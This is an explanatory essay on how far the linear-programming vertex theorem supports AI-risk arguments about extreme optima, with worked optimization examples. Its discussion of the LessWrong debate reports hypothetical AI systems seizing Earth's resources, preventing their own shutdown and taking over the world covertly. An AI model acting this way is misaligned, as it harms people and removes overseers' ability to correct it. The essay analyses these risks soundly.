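# Limits of the linear-programming analogy for AI goal maximization

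## Linear programs, their corners, and the argument drawn from them about AI

Linear programming is a mathematical method for dividing scarce resources among competing uses as well as possible. Mathematicians and economists developed it in the 1930s and 1940s for production planning and military logistics, and companies now use it to schedule airline crews, blend petroleum and choose investments. If every allowed option is drawn as a point, the options together form a shape with flat sides. The best-known theorem in linear programming is that, under mild conditions, at least one of the best options is at a corner of this shape.

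Since about 2014, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have applied this fact to AI systems. They argue that a powerful system pursuing a stated goal will, like a linear-program solver, settle on an extreme option, and often one that its designers never wanted. Critics of this *vertex picture* answer that the options open to a real system do not form a flat-sided shape, that real goals are not linear, and that trained neural networks do not choose the way a linear-program solver does. Judging between the two sides requires care about what the theorem states, which a small example can help clarify.

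### A brewery with three scarce ingredients

A linear program is a problem of maximizing a weighted sum of variables, the *objective*, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The options that satisfy every constraint make up the *feasible set*. Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Linear Programming*, a set of slides that accompanies their textbook on algorithms, use a brewery that makes ale and beer. A barrel of ale earns $13 and a barrel of beer $23. With A for barrels of ale and B for barrels of beer, the brewer wants to maximize 13A + 23B within three limits:

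- corn: 5A + 15B ≤ 480 pounds
- hops: 4A + 4B ≤ 160 ounces
- malt: 35A + 20B ≤ 1,190 pounds

Neither A nor B can be negative, and fractions of a barrel are allowed. On a graph, each limit rules out everything on one side of a straight line, leaving a polygon with five corners. The polygon is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture, or weighted average, of any two of its points.

| Ale | Beer | Corn left | Hops left | Malt left | Profit | Profit if ale earned $24 |
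|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 480 | 160 | 1,190 | $0 | $0 |
| 34 | 0 | 310 | 24 | 0 | $442 | $816 |
| 26 | 14 | 140 | 0 | 0 | $660 | $946 |
| 12 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 210 | $800 | $932 |
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 550 | $736 | $736 |

All the plans that earn $442 lie on one straight line, and all the plans that earn $736 lie on a parallel line farther from the origin. As the line slides outward with its slope unchanged, it last touches the polygon at a corner, in this case 12 barrels of ale and 28 of beer, worth $800. The last contact cannot be in the interior, because from there the brewer can move a little in any direction, including one that raises profit. It also cannot be a single point partway along a side, because a step along the side one way or the other earns more unless the side is parallel to the profit line.

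A short calculation shows that no other plan earns more. Profit in dollars, 13A + 23B, equals (5A + 15B) + 2 × (4A + 4B), which is the pounds of corn used plus twice the ounces of hops used. The brewer has 480 pounds of corn and 160 ounces of hops, so no plan can earn more than 480 + 2 × 160 = 800 dollars.

That identity also explains what happens to quantities missing from the objective. Suppose the brewer's family would like some leftover corn for their hens, but the program doesn't include the hens. Each pound of corn left over costs a dollar of profit, and each ounce of hops costs two dollars, so the best plan leaves none of either. The plan does leave 210 pounds of malt after using 980 (the final step of the slides misprints the leftover as 110), which is at neither end of the possible range of zero to 1,190 pounds. More malt would add nothing to profit at this plan, so maximizing profit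 doesn't push the leftover toward zero.

The brewery problem has five quantities (ale, beer and the three leftovers) and three equations relating them, so at least 5 − 3 = 2 of the quantities must be zero at any corner. Every row of the table has exactly two zeros. At the best plan, both happen to be leftovers.

As the objective changes gradually, the best plan can stay the same over a long stretch and then change sharply at a single point. If the profit on a barrel of ale rises from $13 to $20, the best plan is still 12 barrels of ale and 28 of beer. It stays the best until ale earns as much as beer. At $24, the best plan is 26 barrels of ale and 14 of beer. Beer output halves, 140 pounds of corn are left for the hens, and there is no spare malt.

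### What the theorem states

The brewery is a case of a general result. As *LP Formulation and Geometry*, a chapter of lecture notes, states it: if a linear program has an optimal solution, and its feasible set has an extreme point, then some extreme point is optimal. An *extreme point* of a convex set is a point that is not a mixture of two other points in the set. For a shape with flat sides, the extreme points are exactly the corners, or *vertices*. (In a disk, by contrast, every point on the rim is an extreme point, though a disk has no corners in the everyday sense.)

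Both conditions are needed. A brewer with unlimited ingredients has no best plan, because a larger plan is always better. A feasible set may also have no corners. For example, an endless horizontal strip between two parallel lines has none, and its highest points form a line. Requiring that no variable be negative, as the brewery problem does, rules out sets without corners.

The proof starts with an optimal point that is not a vertex. Such a point is a weighted average of two other feasible points, and because the objective is linear, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. Neither score can exceed the optimum, so both must equal it, and the score is constant along the line through the two points. Moving along this line until a constraint blocks further movement gives another optimal point. If that point is not a vertex, the same step applies again. Each step removes one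 dimension of possible movement, so after finitely many steps the point is a vertex with the same score as the starting point.

The word "some" in the theorem allows for ties. When ale and beer both earn $23 a barrel, the profit line runs parallel to the hops limit, and every plan on the side between (12, 28) and (26, 14) earns $920. That whole side, a *face* (flat part of the boundary) of the polygon, is then optimal. The software determines which of these plans the brewer gets. The *simplex method*, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at a corner, moves to a neighboring corner with a better score, and stops when no neighbor is better. With the original prices it can go from (0, 0) to (0, 32) to (12, 28). It always returns a vertex, even in a tie. *Interior-point methods*, a later family, approach the answer through the inside of the feasible set, and in a tie they return a point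 inside the optimal face. The brewer could get a plan of about 19 barrels of ale and 21 of beer, which earns the same profit and leaves 70 pounds of corn and 105 pounds of malt, so there is feed for the hens.

So the theorem guarantees that searching only the corners can find a best option, but not that every best option is a corner or that a given solver will pick a corner. Pictures of polygons can also mislead about problems with many variables. Dantzig had expected his method to pass through too many corners to be practical, but it usually needed very few steps. "One's intuition in higher dimensional space is not worth a damn!" he remarked in 1984, in a passage Sedgewick and Wayne reproduce.

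### Dantzig's diet

Dantzig also described living with an optimal solution. One of the first tests of the simplex method was to find the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. This question has practical uses. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recalls that the US poverty line grew out of a proposal to multiply the cost of a cheap but adequate diet by three. In the fall of 1947, nine clerks with hand-operated calculators spent about 120 person-days solving a version with 9 equations and 77 unknowns. Their diet cost $39.69 a year at 1939 prices, 24 cents less than the one the economist George Stigler had found with a shortcut. A vertex of that problem has at most nine non-zero quantities, so at least 68 of the 77 are zero, which may not be surprising for the cheapest possible diet.

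Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that in the early 1950s, when he worked at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight. He used a linear program to choose his meals, capping his intake at 1,500 calories a day and entering data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer. Since the trouble with diets is hunger, he wanted to maximize the feeling of being full rather than minimize cost. He measured fullness by the weight of each food minus the weight of its water.

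His wife, Anne, found the first menu a bit weird but conceivable, except for the 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the program treated it as very filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The second menu also looked plausible, except that it included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The next menu included two pounds of bran, and when he capped the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced it. Anne then put him on a diet she had devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

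These menus went wrong for different reasons. The vinegar appeared because the data gave the wrong water content for it, and the correct figure would have removed it. The bouillon had the same cause as the hens' corn. Dantzig cared about salt, but the program had no term for it, so the amount rose until it was inedible. The bran and molasses show what tends to happen after a repair. Capping one food did not change the measure of fullness, so the program switched to the next-best source of the same nutrients. Most of each menu was apparently ordinary, though, with only one absurd item at a time.

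Dantzig told the story for laughs about forty years later, and his program was an actual linear program, so the story cannot show that other kinds of optimizer behave this way. It does show that a competent person can leave out something so obvious that his doctor saw no need to write it down, even when working on a problem he understood better than anyone alive.

### How the theorem reached AI

In *The Myth Of AI*, published on Edge.org in November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier dismissed talk of machines taking over as a kind of religion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was among those who replied. His *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) considers a system whose goal depends on only k of the n variables that describe its situation. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If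 people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who was granted a wish he turned out not to want.

The sentence doesn't mention linear programming, but the brewery example fits it well. The objective depends on two of five quantities, and of the other three, two go to zero and one does not, so "often" is the right word. An omitted variable goes to an extreme when it competes with something the objective rewards. If it competes with nothing, changing it doesn't affect how well the objective can be met, and its value depends on how the solver breaks ties. For example, suppose the options form a cube and the goal is to go as far as possible along one edge direction. Every point on the far face is then optimal. The simplex method would return one of that face's four corners, with both of the other variables at a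 limit, while an interior-point method would return a point near the middle of the face, with both at moderate values.

A few months later, Nate Soares made the link to linear programming explicit in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The report starts from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a simple program to recognize happy faces, voices and gestures, and then build a powerful system whose actions would lead to as many of these as possible. Soares pictures the outcomes as a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in one small region of this space, where such objects are people about two meters tall whose lives matter.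 The count is highest outside this region, because smaller objects can exist in larger numbers, and the smallest things that can imitate a smile have little or no moral worth. A system that maximizes the count would therefore fill the world with small animatronic figures. Hibbard later acknowledged this flaw in his proposal.

To explain why this is no accident, Soares cites the vertex theorem and says that for "intuitively similar reasons" the best solution to a goal tends to lie on a vertex, edge or face of the space of possibilities. He quotes Russell's sentence in support. Yet the smile example depends on a trade-off between the number of figures and their size. If the space were a cube, the figures could be any size even when their number was at its maximum. Soares needs a shared resource that the system can use for either more figures or larger ones, like the shared resource that drives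 the corn to zero in the brewery example.

His report also describes a real case, which makes a somewhat different point. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. This solution need not be extreme in any variable the researchers had considered. The trouble arose because they had not thought of radio reception as part of the problem. A solution can be *atypical*, meaning rare under ordinary behavior, wherever it lies in the space of possible solutions.

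### A theorem and a conjecture, hedged alike

The passage about vertices was later reworded. When the report came out in 2015, it stated that in linear programming the maximum "tends to occur on a vertex of the space", and that, similarly, the best solution to a goal "tends to occur on an edge (hyperface)" of the space of possibilities. A *hyperface* here is a flat side of the space, with any number of dimensions.

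In the comments under Soares's announcement of *The Value Learning Problem*, a reader objected that the paper's claims ranged from uncontroversial theorems to statements that were probably false as written, with no difference in wording to distinguish them. The reader's main example was the two sentences about linear programming. The reader saw no need for "tends to" in the first: "I think this is just a theorem!" The second was hedged about as much, but it used "tends" in a much weaker sense. Its conclusion was also weaker, since a point on a face has to meet far fewer constraints exactly than a point at a vertex.

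One commenter in the thread confirmed that if an optimum exists, at least one vertex is optimal, and credited another commenter, RyanCarey, with observing that an optimal face has its own vertices. The same person also pointed out the difference between simplex and interior-point solutions.

Soares thanked the reader and changed the text. He now calls the first statement a theorem and mentions that the maximum sometimes includes a whole edge. He presents the second as based on intuition and widens it to "a vertex (or edge, or hyperface)". MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New report*, has a May 2016 note about a further revision, which a workshop on AI ethics had accepted.

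The reader complained about tone, but the complaint also applies to the substance. The theorem covers linear objectives on flat-sided convex sets, whereas the sentence about goals extends to any goal and any set of options, and no theorem supports it. Rewording made this gap visible but didn't narrow it. The later text supports the broader claim only with a statement from Russell, qualified by "often", and a handful of examples.

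### The argument at its strongest

*Edge instantiation*, a wiki page by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (last edited in March 2016), is the fullest statement of the general claim. Yudkowsky proposes, as a hypothesis, that for most goals people might try to write down or teach, the maximum will lie at an edge of the space of solutions that looks like a "weird extreme" to them. He relies on imagined cases and does not use the vertex theorem.

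In one passage, Yudkowsky distinguishes his claim from the weaker one that instructions are ambiguous. Many objects count as smiling faces, so a system that picked one at random might well give its designers something odd. Yudkowsky argues that maximizing is worse than picking at random. Making as many smiling faces as possible requires making them as small as possible, so a maximizer is predictably biased toward the odd cases.

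He also expects simple repairs to fail. In one scenario someone tells a system to fill a cauldron, and it floods the building, because its goal gave a higher score to more water. The designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It then builds helpers, keeping within the limit as it does so, and the helpers flood the building. Anyone who has read about the bran and the molasses will recognize the pattern, with the difference that Dantzig's substitution happened. (Yudkowsky extends the worry to goals with only two values, done and not done, on the ground that a system can always try to make success a little more certain.)

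He says the argument assumes that intelligence alone does not lead a system to pursue what its designers meant, and that human values are complicated. If those values were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring option would be the one people wanted, however extreme it looked. An extreme option is harmful only when the objective leaves something out. He therefore proposes building a system whose goals cover everything people care about, one that does not push hard toward any maximum, or one that avoids large effects on the world. He regarded all three problems as unsolved when he wrote.

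The argument does not assume that AI systems solve linear programs. Designers write down a goal that covers only part of what they care about, and the part they include draws on the same matter, energy, time or money as the part they leave out. A search that ranks options by the stated goal will then accept any exchange that raises the score, however much it harms the omitted part, just as the brewery gives up its last pound of spare corn for a dollar. A stronger search finds more of these exchanges and carries them further, so its results drift in a predictable direction away from the ordinary cases the designers had in mind. It may still behave well while its options are few. For example, making people happy is the easiest way to produce smiles until a system can manufacture faces. Good behavior in that period is therefore poor evidence of how the system will behave later.

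On this reading, the linear program is an illustration, the simplest one that shows the whole mechanism and lets anyone check the arithmetic. It is also unusually favorable to the argument, because the rate of exchange in the brewery never changes. The last pound of corn adds exactly as much profit as the first, so the exchange continues until a constraint stops it.

### Policies, proxies and KL divergence

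In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. The *base policy* is the model's behavior before the optimization under discussion, for example a language model's behavior just after training on a large body of text.

A *proxy objective* is the score the system is given to maximize, and the *true objective* is what its designers want. Dantzig's proxy was dry weight, and his true objective was to be slim, healthy and not hungry. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate the same distinction with King Midas, who specifies his preferences inaccurately to a genie that optimizes the specification. An *omitted variable*, such as Dantzig's salt, is something the designers care about that the proxy does not include.

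*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ in a given situation, it is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). It is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose a base policy chooses between two replies with equal probability. A new policy that picks the first reply 90 percent of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from it, and one that always picks the first has ln 2, or about 0.69. If the new policy sometimes takes an action to which the base policy gave zero probability, the divergence is infinite. Researchers use KL divergence as one measure of *optimization pressure*, which is how hard a process selects for a high score.

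## The objection that real options are non-convex, discrete and uncertain

The brewer can carry out any mixture of two workable plans, can brew a third of a barrel, and knows every price in advance. Few real decisions are like that. A company can put its factory in one city or another but not halfway between them, it can't buy 1.86 trucks, and it doesn't know what next year's customers will want. Real options therefore don't form a polygon, and critics of the vertex picture conclude that a theorem about polygons doesn't apply to an AI system acting in the world. But much of the theorem still holds when the options don't form a polygon.

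### Gaps between the options

If the available options are points on a page, a rubber band stretched around them encloses their *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The hull consists of every mixture of the options, including many that are unavailable, such as a factory halfway between two cities. But under a linear objective, as in the proof of the vertex theorem, a mixture's score is the same mixture of the scores of the options in it, so it cannot exceed the best of them. The highest score in the hull is therefore also the highest score among the real options.

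If the set of options is *compact*, meaning that it doesn't extend to infinity and includes its own edges, then some best point of the hull is an extreme point, by the same reasoning as for the brewery's polygon. Every extreme point of the hull is a real option, because any point the hull adds is a mixture of other points. So a system that maximizes a linear score can always find a best option among the extreme points, even when the set of options is irregular and has gaps.

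Mathematical chemists rely on the fact that a linear index never reaches its optimum at a point inside the convex hull of the options. *ChemicHull* (2025) presents an online tool that uses this fact to find the molecules with the highest or lowest value of a numerical index. The tool treats each molecule as a network of atoms and bonds, and each network gives a point. The points are finite in number with gaps between them, but the tool can still work with their hull. In a small example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 1) lie inside the hull, so no choice of weights makes them optimal.

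Gaps can even make a linear maximizer more extreme. Suppose a city can use a vacant lot for housing, for a park, or for half of each, and planners rate each option from 0 to 10 for housing and for greenery. All housing gets (10, 0) and all park gets (0, 10). The split, a cramped building beside a strip of grass, gets (4, 4). Many residents might still like the split best, and it is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other option is better on one count without being worse on the other. But a linear maximizer with positive weights never chooses it. With weight u on housing and v on greenery, the options score 10u, 10v and 4u + 4v. The larger of 10u and 10v is at least their average, 5u + 5v, which is more than 4u + 4v.

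A better design for the split might rate (6, 6). It would then win whenever neither weight was more than one and a half times the other. This design lies beyond the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), while the poor split falls short of it. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves the general rule that positive weights never select an option that is worse than some mixture of the others. Here the mixture is (5, 5), which the city cannot build. The poor split still loses because, whatever the positive weights, one of the two options in that mixture beats it.

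Engineers often run into this problem because they commonly combine several aims into a weighted sum, then vary the weights to see which designs result. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that this method can find every efficient design if the set of achievable results, together with everything worse than them, is convex. Many applications fail this condition, including topology optimization, in which a computer decides where to put material in a part. Some efficient designs then never appear under any weights. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019), on the design of ceramic components, warns that the method may miss "relevant compromise solutions", though it usually gives at least a rough picture of the trade-off.

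*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes software that lets people state their priorities in ordinary language, and tests it on assigning food orders to couriers. The paper notes the same limit on weighted sums, and adds that scores based on closeness to a target can reach every efficient option. Such scores aren't linear, so they belong to a different objection.

Developers who train language models also add up separate scores, such as those for helpfulness and safety. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) criticizes fixed weights because they provably miss any non-convex part of the trade-off, and proposes changing the weights during training. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) adds that a weighted sum lets a gain in helpfulness offset a breach of safety requirements that should be non-negotiable. It argues that in hard cases the result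 can be "extreme endpoint behavior" or a bland average that looks reasonable but fails the actual requirements. The mathematics behind these warnings is sound, but how non-convex the trade-offs of real language models are is an empirical question, and a policy that randomizes between actions can remove some of the non-convexity.

### Searches that stop early

The hull argument shows where the best option lies, but a system still has to find it, and non-convexity is a real problem for that search. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of a farmer who wants a rectangular field with a large area and a short fence. The efficient fields are the squares, since no other rectangle encloses as much area with the same length of fence. If the farmer weights the two aims equally, the score is the area minus the perimeter, so a square with sides of length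 s scores s² − 4s.

Calculus gives one candidate for the optimum, the 2-by-2 square, where a tiny change in either side barely affects the score. It scores −4, the worst of any square. The book concludes that the weighted sum has no best field, because the score keeps rising as the field grows. But if the farmer's land limits each side to 10, the best field is the full 10-by-10 square, which scores 60. The possible fields form a non-convex set when plotted by fence length and area, but the score is linear in those two quantities, so the hull argument applies and the optimum is at an end of the range.

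Suppose the farmer improves the field by small steps. If it starts as a 1-by-1 square, every small enlargement costs more in fence than it adds in area, so the farmer shrinks the field until nothing is left. Having no field scores zero and is a *local optimum*, better than anything nearby but not the best overall. If the field starts as a 3-by-3 square, every small enlargement helps, so the farmer ends up with the whole 10 by 10.

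In a linear program, every local optimum is also a global one. From any plan that isn't optimal, a step straight toward a better plan stays inside the convex feasible set and raises the score. That is why the simplex method can stop at a corner with no better neighbor. Without convexity, a step-by-step search can get stuck at a plan that is only locally optimal, and where it ends depends on where it began. Predicting a system's behavior from its global optimum therefore assumes that the system's search is good enough to find that optimum.

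A search that gets stuck need not stop somewhere moderate. The farmer who started small ended with no field at all. When the score is linear in the quantities that the search adjusts, a local optimum must lie on the boundary of the feasible set, because from any interior point some small step would raise the score. The optimum may still be in a dent in the boundary, well away from any extreme point of the hull. A search ends in the interior only if it runs out of time or improves too slowly to reach the boundary.

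Some options are also impossible to reach from others. *AGI is likely to be cautious* is a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). In the comments, the post's author observes that textbook optimization methods let a solver set its variables to any value, whatever values they had before, but that some changes in the real world can't be undone. He gives the example of a black hole swallowing the Earth, after which nothing could bring back the situation in which he was typing his comment.

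The obvious repair is to count as options only the plans that a system could carry out from its current situation. The hull argument then applies to this smaller set. Its extremes may be much milder than those of everything physically possible, so the theorem still holds but gives less reason for alarm. How much less depends on what the system can do, which geometry alone doesn't determine.

### Options that come in whole units

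The vertex picture fails more visibly when options come in whole units. *Integer Programming*, a textbook chapter, gives a small example that can be pictured as loading a van with room for 13 cubic feet. Large crates take up 7 cubic feet and are worth $21 each, and small ones take up 4 and are worth $11. With x large crates and y small ones, the problem is to maximize 21x + 11y subject to 7x + 4y ≤ 13. Because x and y must be whole numbers, only six loads fit.

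| Large crates | Small crates | Space used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | $11 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | $22 |
| 0 | 3 | 12 | $33 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | $21 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | $32 |

If the driver could cut up crates, the best load would be 13/7 (about 1.86) large crates, worth $39. Large crates are worth slightly more per cubic foot, so they would fill the van. With whole crates, the best load is three small ones. Rounding the fractional answer doesn't help, because two large crates don't fit and one alone is worth only $21.

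So the linear program's solution, a van full of large crates, is far from the real optimum, which has none. Someone who used a smooth model of an AI system's options to predict which quantities the system would drive to zero could make the same mistake.

The optimum is still an extreme point, but of the hull of the six loads. This hull is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the best load is (0, 3). *New Bounds for the Vertices of the Integer Hull* (2020) states that, for any linear objective, if a whole-number problem has a finite optimum, some corner of the hull of whole-number plans is optimal. When the number of variables is small and fixed, a computer can list all these corners and pick the best, as *Nonlinear Integer Programming* (2009) explains. In general, whole-number problems are much harder than linear programs. Real ones can have billions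 of feasible plans, so a system may have to settle for a good plan rather than the best one.

Because crates come in whole units, the best load also leaves one cubic foot empty, which the driver could use for something the objective doesn't mention, such as a coat. But the empty space must be less than 4 cubic feet, or another small crate would fit.

Indivisible costs can push a plan further toward an extreme. In an example from the same chapter, a clothing company can make shirts, shorts and pants, and must pay a fixed weekly rent for each type of machine it uses. The first version of the program is deliberately faulty and lets the company make clothes without renting machines, so the best plan is 30 shirts and 10 pairs of pants, with no machines rented. With the error corrected, the best plan is 25 pairs of pants and nothing else, because a second product would not earn back its rent.

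Yes-or-no decisions expose a weakness in what remains of the theorem. Suppose an investor with $14,000 considers four projects, which cost $5,000, $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000 and are worth $16,000, $22,000, $12,000 and $8,000. If the investor could buy fractions of projects, the best choice would be the first two and half of the third. If each project must be bought whole or not at all, the best choice is the last three, worth $42,000 in total, even though the first project has the highest return per dollar.

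Each plan can be written as a list of zeros and ones, such as (0, 1, 1, 1). No such list is a weighted average of other such lists, because an average of zeros and ones can equal 0 or 1 only if all the numbers are the same. Every plan is therefore an extreme point of the convex hull, including the best, the worst and the most ordinary. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't rule out any plan. If an AI system's choices are mostly yes-or-no choices like these, being an extreme point is no reason to expect its plan to be strange.

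### Not knowing what will happen

*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues mainly from uncertainty. It says Russell's claim that unconstrained variables go to extreme values is unlikely to hold in practice, because such extremes are likely only "if the environment is perfectly known". Its example is a very capable system that wants as many paperclips as possible. The system could use the resources of the solar system to make them, but it doesn't know everything about the universe. Undiscovered physics might make the plan a poor one, or a distant hostile intelligence might notice the power output and destroy the system. The paper therefore expects many intelligent systems to hesitate before pushing variables to extremes, particularly when they can't undo the result. They would mostly gather knowledge and protect themselves, and make paperclips only from resources they were sure they could spare.

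The claim about perfect knowledge is wrong if taken literally, as the brewery example shows. Suppose a barrel of ale will earn either $2 or $24, with equal chances, and the brewer must choose a plan before finding out which. Ale earns $13 on average, the same as in the original problem, so every plan has the same *expected profit* (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) as before. The best plan is still at the same corner, 12 barrels of ale and 28 of beer, even though the brewer knows much less.

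Choosing between two plans at random wouldn't help either. A lottery that picks one plan with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p has an expected score of p times the first plan's expected score plus 1 − p times the second's, which can't exceed the higher of the two. This is the hull argument with probabilities as the mixing proportions, and it holds however curved the underlying score is.

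Carrying out a blend of two plans is different from tossing a coin between them, and uncertainty can move the optimum to a blend. Suppose ale again earns a guaranteed $13 a barrel, while the brewer can sell either 20 or 32 barrels of beer, with equal chances, and must pour away any left unsold. Each barrel of beer after the twentieth sells only half the time, so it earns $11.50 on average, less than a barrel of ale. The best plan is now 20 barrels of each, with an expected profit of $720, compared with $708 at the old corner. The new plan lies partway along a side of the polygon and leaves 80 pounds of corn for the hens.

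This brewer is risk-neutral and cares only about money. The plan moved because the risk of waste gave beer diminishing returns. The new plan is a corner of a larger linear program that has separate variables for the beer sold in each case, so the theorem still holds there, even though the plan looks moderate when measured in barrels.

A dislike of risk can also favor blends. The paperclip system might have to choose between putting all its steel into one of two untried factories, each with an even chance of working, and dividing the steel between them. The expected number of paperclips is the same either way. If the goal is only to maximize the number of paperclips, the system has no reason to divide the steel, and if one factory has slightly better odds, it will put all the steel there. If each additional paperclip matters less than the one before (a concave objective), dividing the steel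 is better. The preference for dividing it comes from the goal, since the odds are the same in both cases.

The post's argument about irreversible steps is stronger. In the earlier example, ale earns either $2 or $24. If the brewer can wait to learn which before brewing, the best plan at $24 earns $946. At $2, the best plan is 32 barrels of beer and no ale, which earns $736. The average is $841, compared with $800 for a brewer who commits in advance. Waiting is therefore worth $41, and a brewer who cares only about profit will wait if the delay costs less than that.

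The brewer keeps all the corn in the barn until the news arrives, then chooses whichever corner the price favors. This leaves the hens 140 pounds of corn at $24 and none at $2. An ordinary maximizer can therefore be patient without any preference for moderation. Uncertainty can also lead to bad choices, because a system that ranks options by noisy estimates tends to pick one it has overestimated.

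Several commenters asked what a patient system would do while it waited. One complained that the post ignored a straightforward claim from optimization theory and had not considered whether the value of information (the brewer's $41) might itself drive a system to extremes. Another suggested that a system worried about unknown corners of the universe might take a good share of Earth's resources to build a better telescope, and make sure that nobody could shut it down in the meantime. The brewer only has to wait for news, but a system that has to gather its own information may need a great deal of matter and energy.

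The same commenter doubted that fear of distant observers would hold a system back, because human activity already gives off visible power and a machine could probably take over the world while giving off less. He also pointed out that an imaginary watcher can justify any action, since we can always suppose it will punish every alternative. This is a serious problem for the appeal to unknown unknowns. They favor restraint only if a system has some reason to think that acting is riskier than holding back, and a system that people might switch off has an obvious reason to think the opposite.

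On irreversibility, the commenter argued that a strong enough system could get an unbreakable hold on Earth by nonlethal means. It would then have plenty of time to decide whether killing people was a mistake. The post's author had already conceded something similar. He thought that caution probably wouldn't make human survival any more likely, since a system could store humanity's DNA data and so keep the option of bringing people back. The paperclip spree, he wrote, would come eventually. (Another commenter agreed that a system might be cautious at first, but expected cautious systems to lose out to a desperate one.)

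When pressed for a better argument, he called the objection fair and offered a rough answer. A system can learn how good a situation is by entering it or by building a model of it. If many situations are irreversible, building a model is safer. He also suspected that extreme values are harder to reverse than moderate ones, but admitted this was handwavy and set it aside as a red herring. He wanted instead to defend the claim that an intelligent system will avoid situations it may not be able to get out of.

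That claim is plausible, and the brewer's $41 supports it. But it is much narrower than the one he began with, because such a system keeps only its own options open. It would count locking a person in a room for decades as a reversible decision. Caution that leaves people in charge would probably have to come from the designers. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post, argues that superintelligent AI could well cause human extinction, but that people might be able to design it to be humble and cautious.

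## The objection that real goals are not linear

The paperclip system had a reason to divide its steel between two factories only if each additional paperclip mattered less than the one before. Most things people care about are like that. A second lunch, for example, is worth less than the first. A linear score gives every unit the same value however many came before it. Critics of the vertex picture therefore attribute its lopsided plans to the linear score, and expect a system with a more realistic goal to choose a more moderate plan.

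### Dividing 100 units

Suppose a town has 100 units of money to divide between roads and schools, with x going to roads and y to schools. Roads have a weight of 0.6 and schools 0.4. The best division depends on the function used to calculate the score from x and y.

| Score | Roads | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6x + 0.4y | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y | 60 | 40 |
| 0.6√x + 0.4√y | about 69 | about 31 |
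| 0.6x² + 0.4y² | 100 | 0 |

Under the linear score, moving a unit from schools to roads always gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, so the town spends everything on roads. Under the logarithm, the next unit adds about 0.6/x if spent on roads and 0.4/y if spent on schools. Both equal 0.01 when roads get 60 and schools get 40, and moving money either way from there lowers the score. The square root levels off more slowly than the logarithm, so its best plan is closer to the corner where roads get everything.

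The logarithm and the square root are *concave*: a mixture of two plans scores at least as much as the same mixture of their scores. The sum of squares is *convex*, so a mixture scores at most that much, and each unit is worth more than the last. Some real spending works this way for a while, since a half-built bridge is useless. The next unit is now equally valuable in both places when roads get 40 and schools get 60, but this is the worst way to spend the whole budget. It scores 2,400, compared with 6,000 for roads alone and 4,000 for schools alone. The vertex theorem also holds for convex scores, so the objection fails if real goals are curved but convex.

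A concave score can also produce a corner. Suppose the town already has 300 units' worth of roads and 300 of schools, has 100 more units to spend, and applies the logarithmic score to the totals. The ideal division of all 700 units would be 420 for roads and 280 for schools. Schools already have more than 280, so all the new money goes to roads. With a budget of 1,000, the town would spend 660 on roads and 340 on schools. A system with a small budget may therefore look like a linear maximizer and become more balanced as it gains resources, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the vertex picture.

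Limits and targets also produce moderate plans. If the score counts road spending only up to 70 units, and is otherwise linear, the best plan is 70 for roads and 30 for schools. Dantzig's cap on bouillon cubes worked this way, but it left the value of every other food linear. If the town has targets of 70 for roads and 20 for schools, with the score −(x − 70)² − (y − 20)², it can meet both exactly with 10 units left over.

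Suppose the town also needs flood defenses, but the score doesn't include them. Flood defenses then get nothing under all four scores in the table. Diminishing returns protect only what the score includes, because the last unit spent on roads still adds a little to the score, while a unit spent on flood defenses adds nothing. The plan of 60 for roads, 40 for schools and zero for flood defenses is no longer at a corner of the possible divisions, but it is still on their boundary. The targets leave some room for flood defenses, because the town can spend the last 10 units on them without lowering its score.

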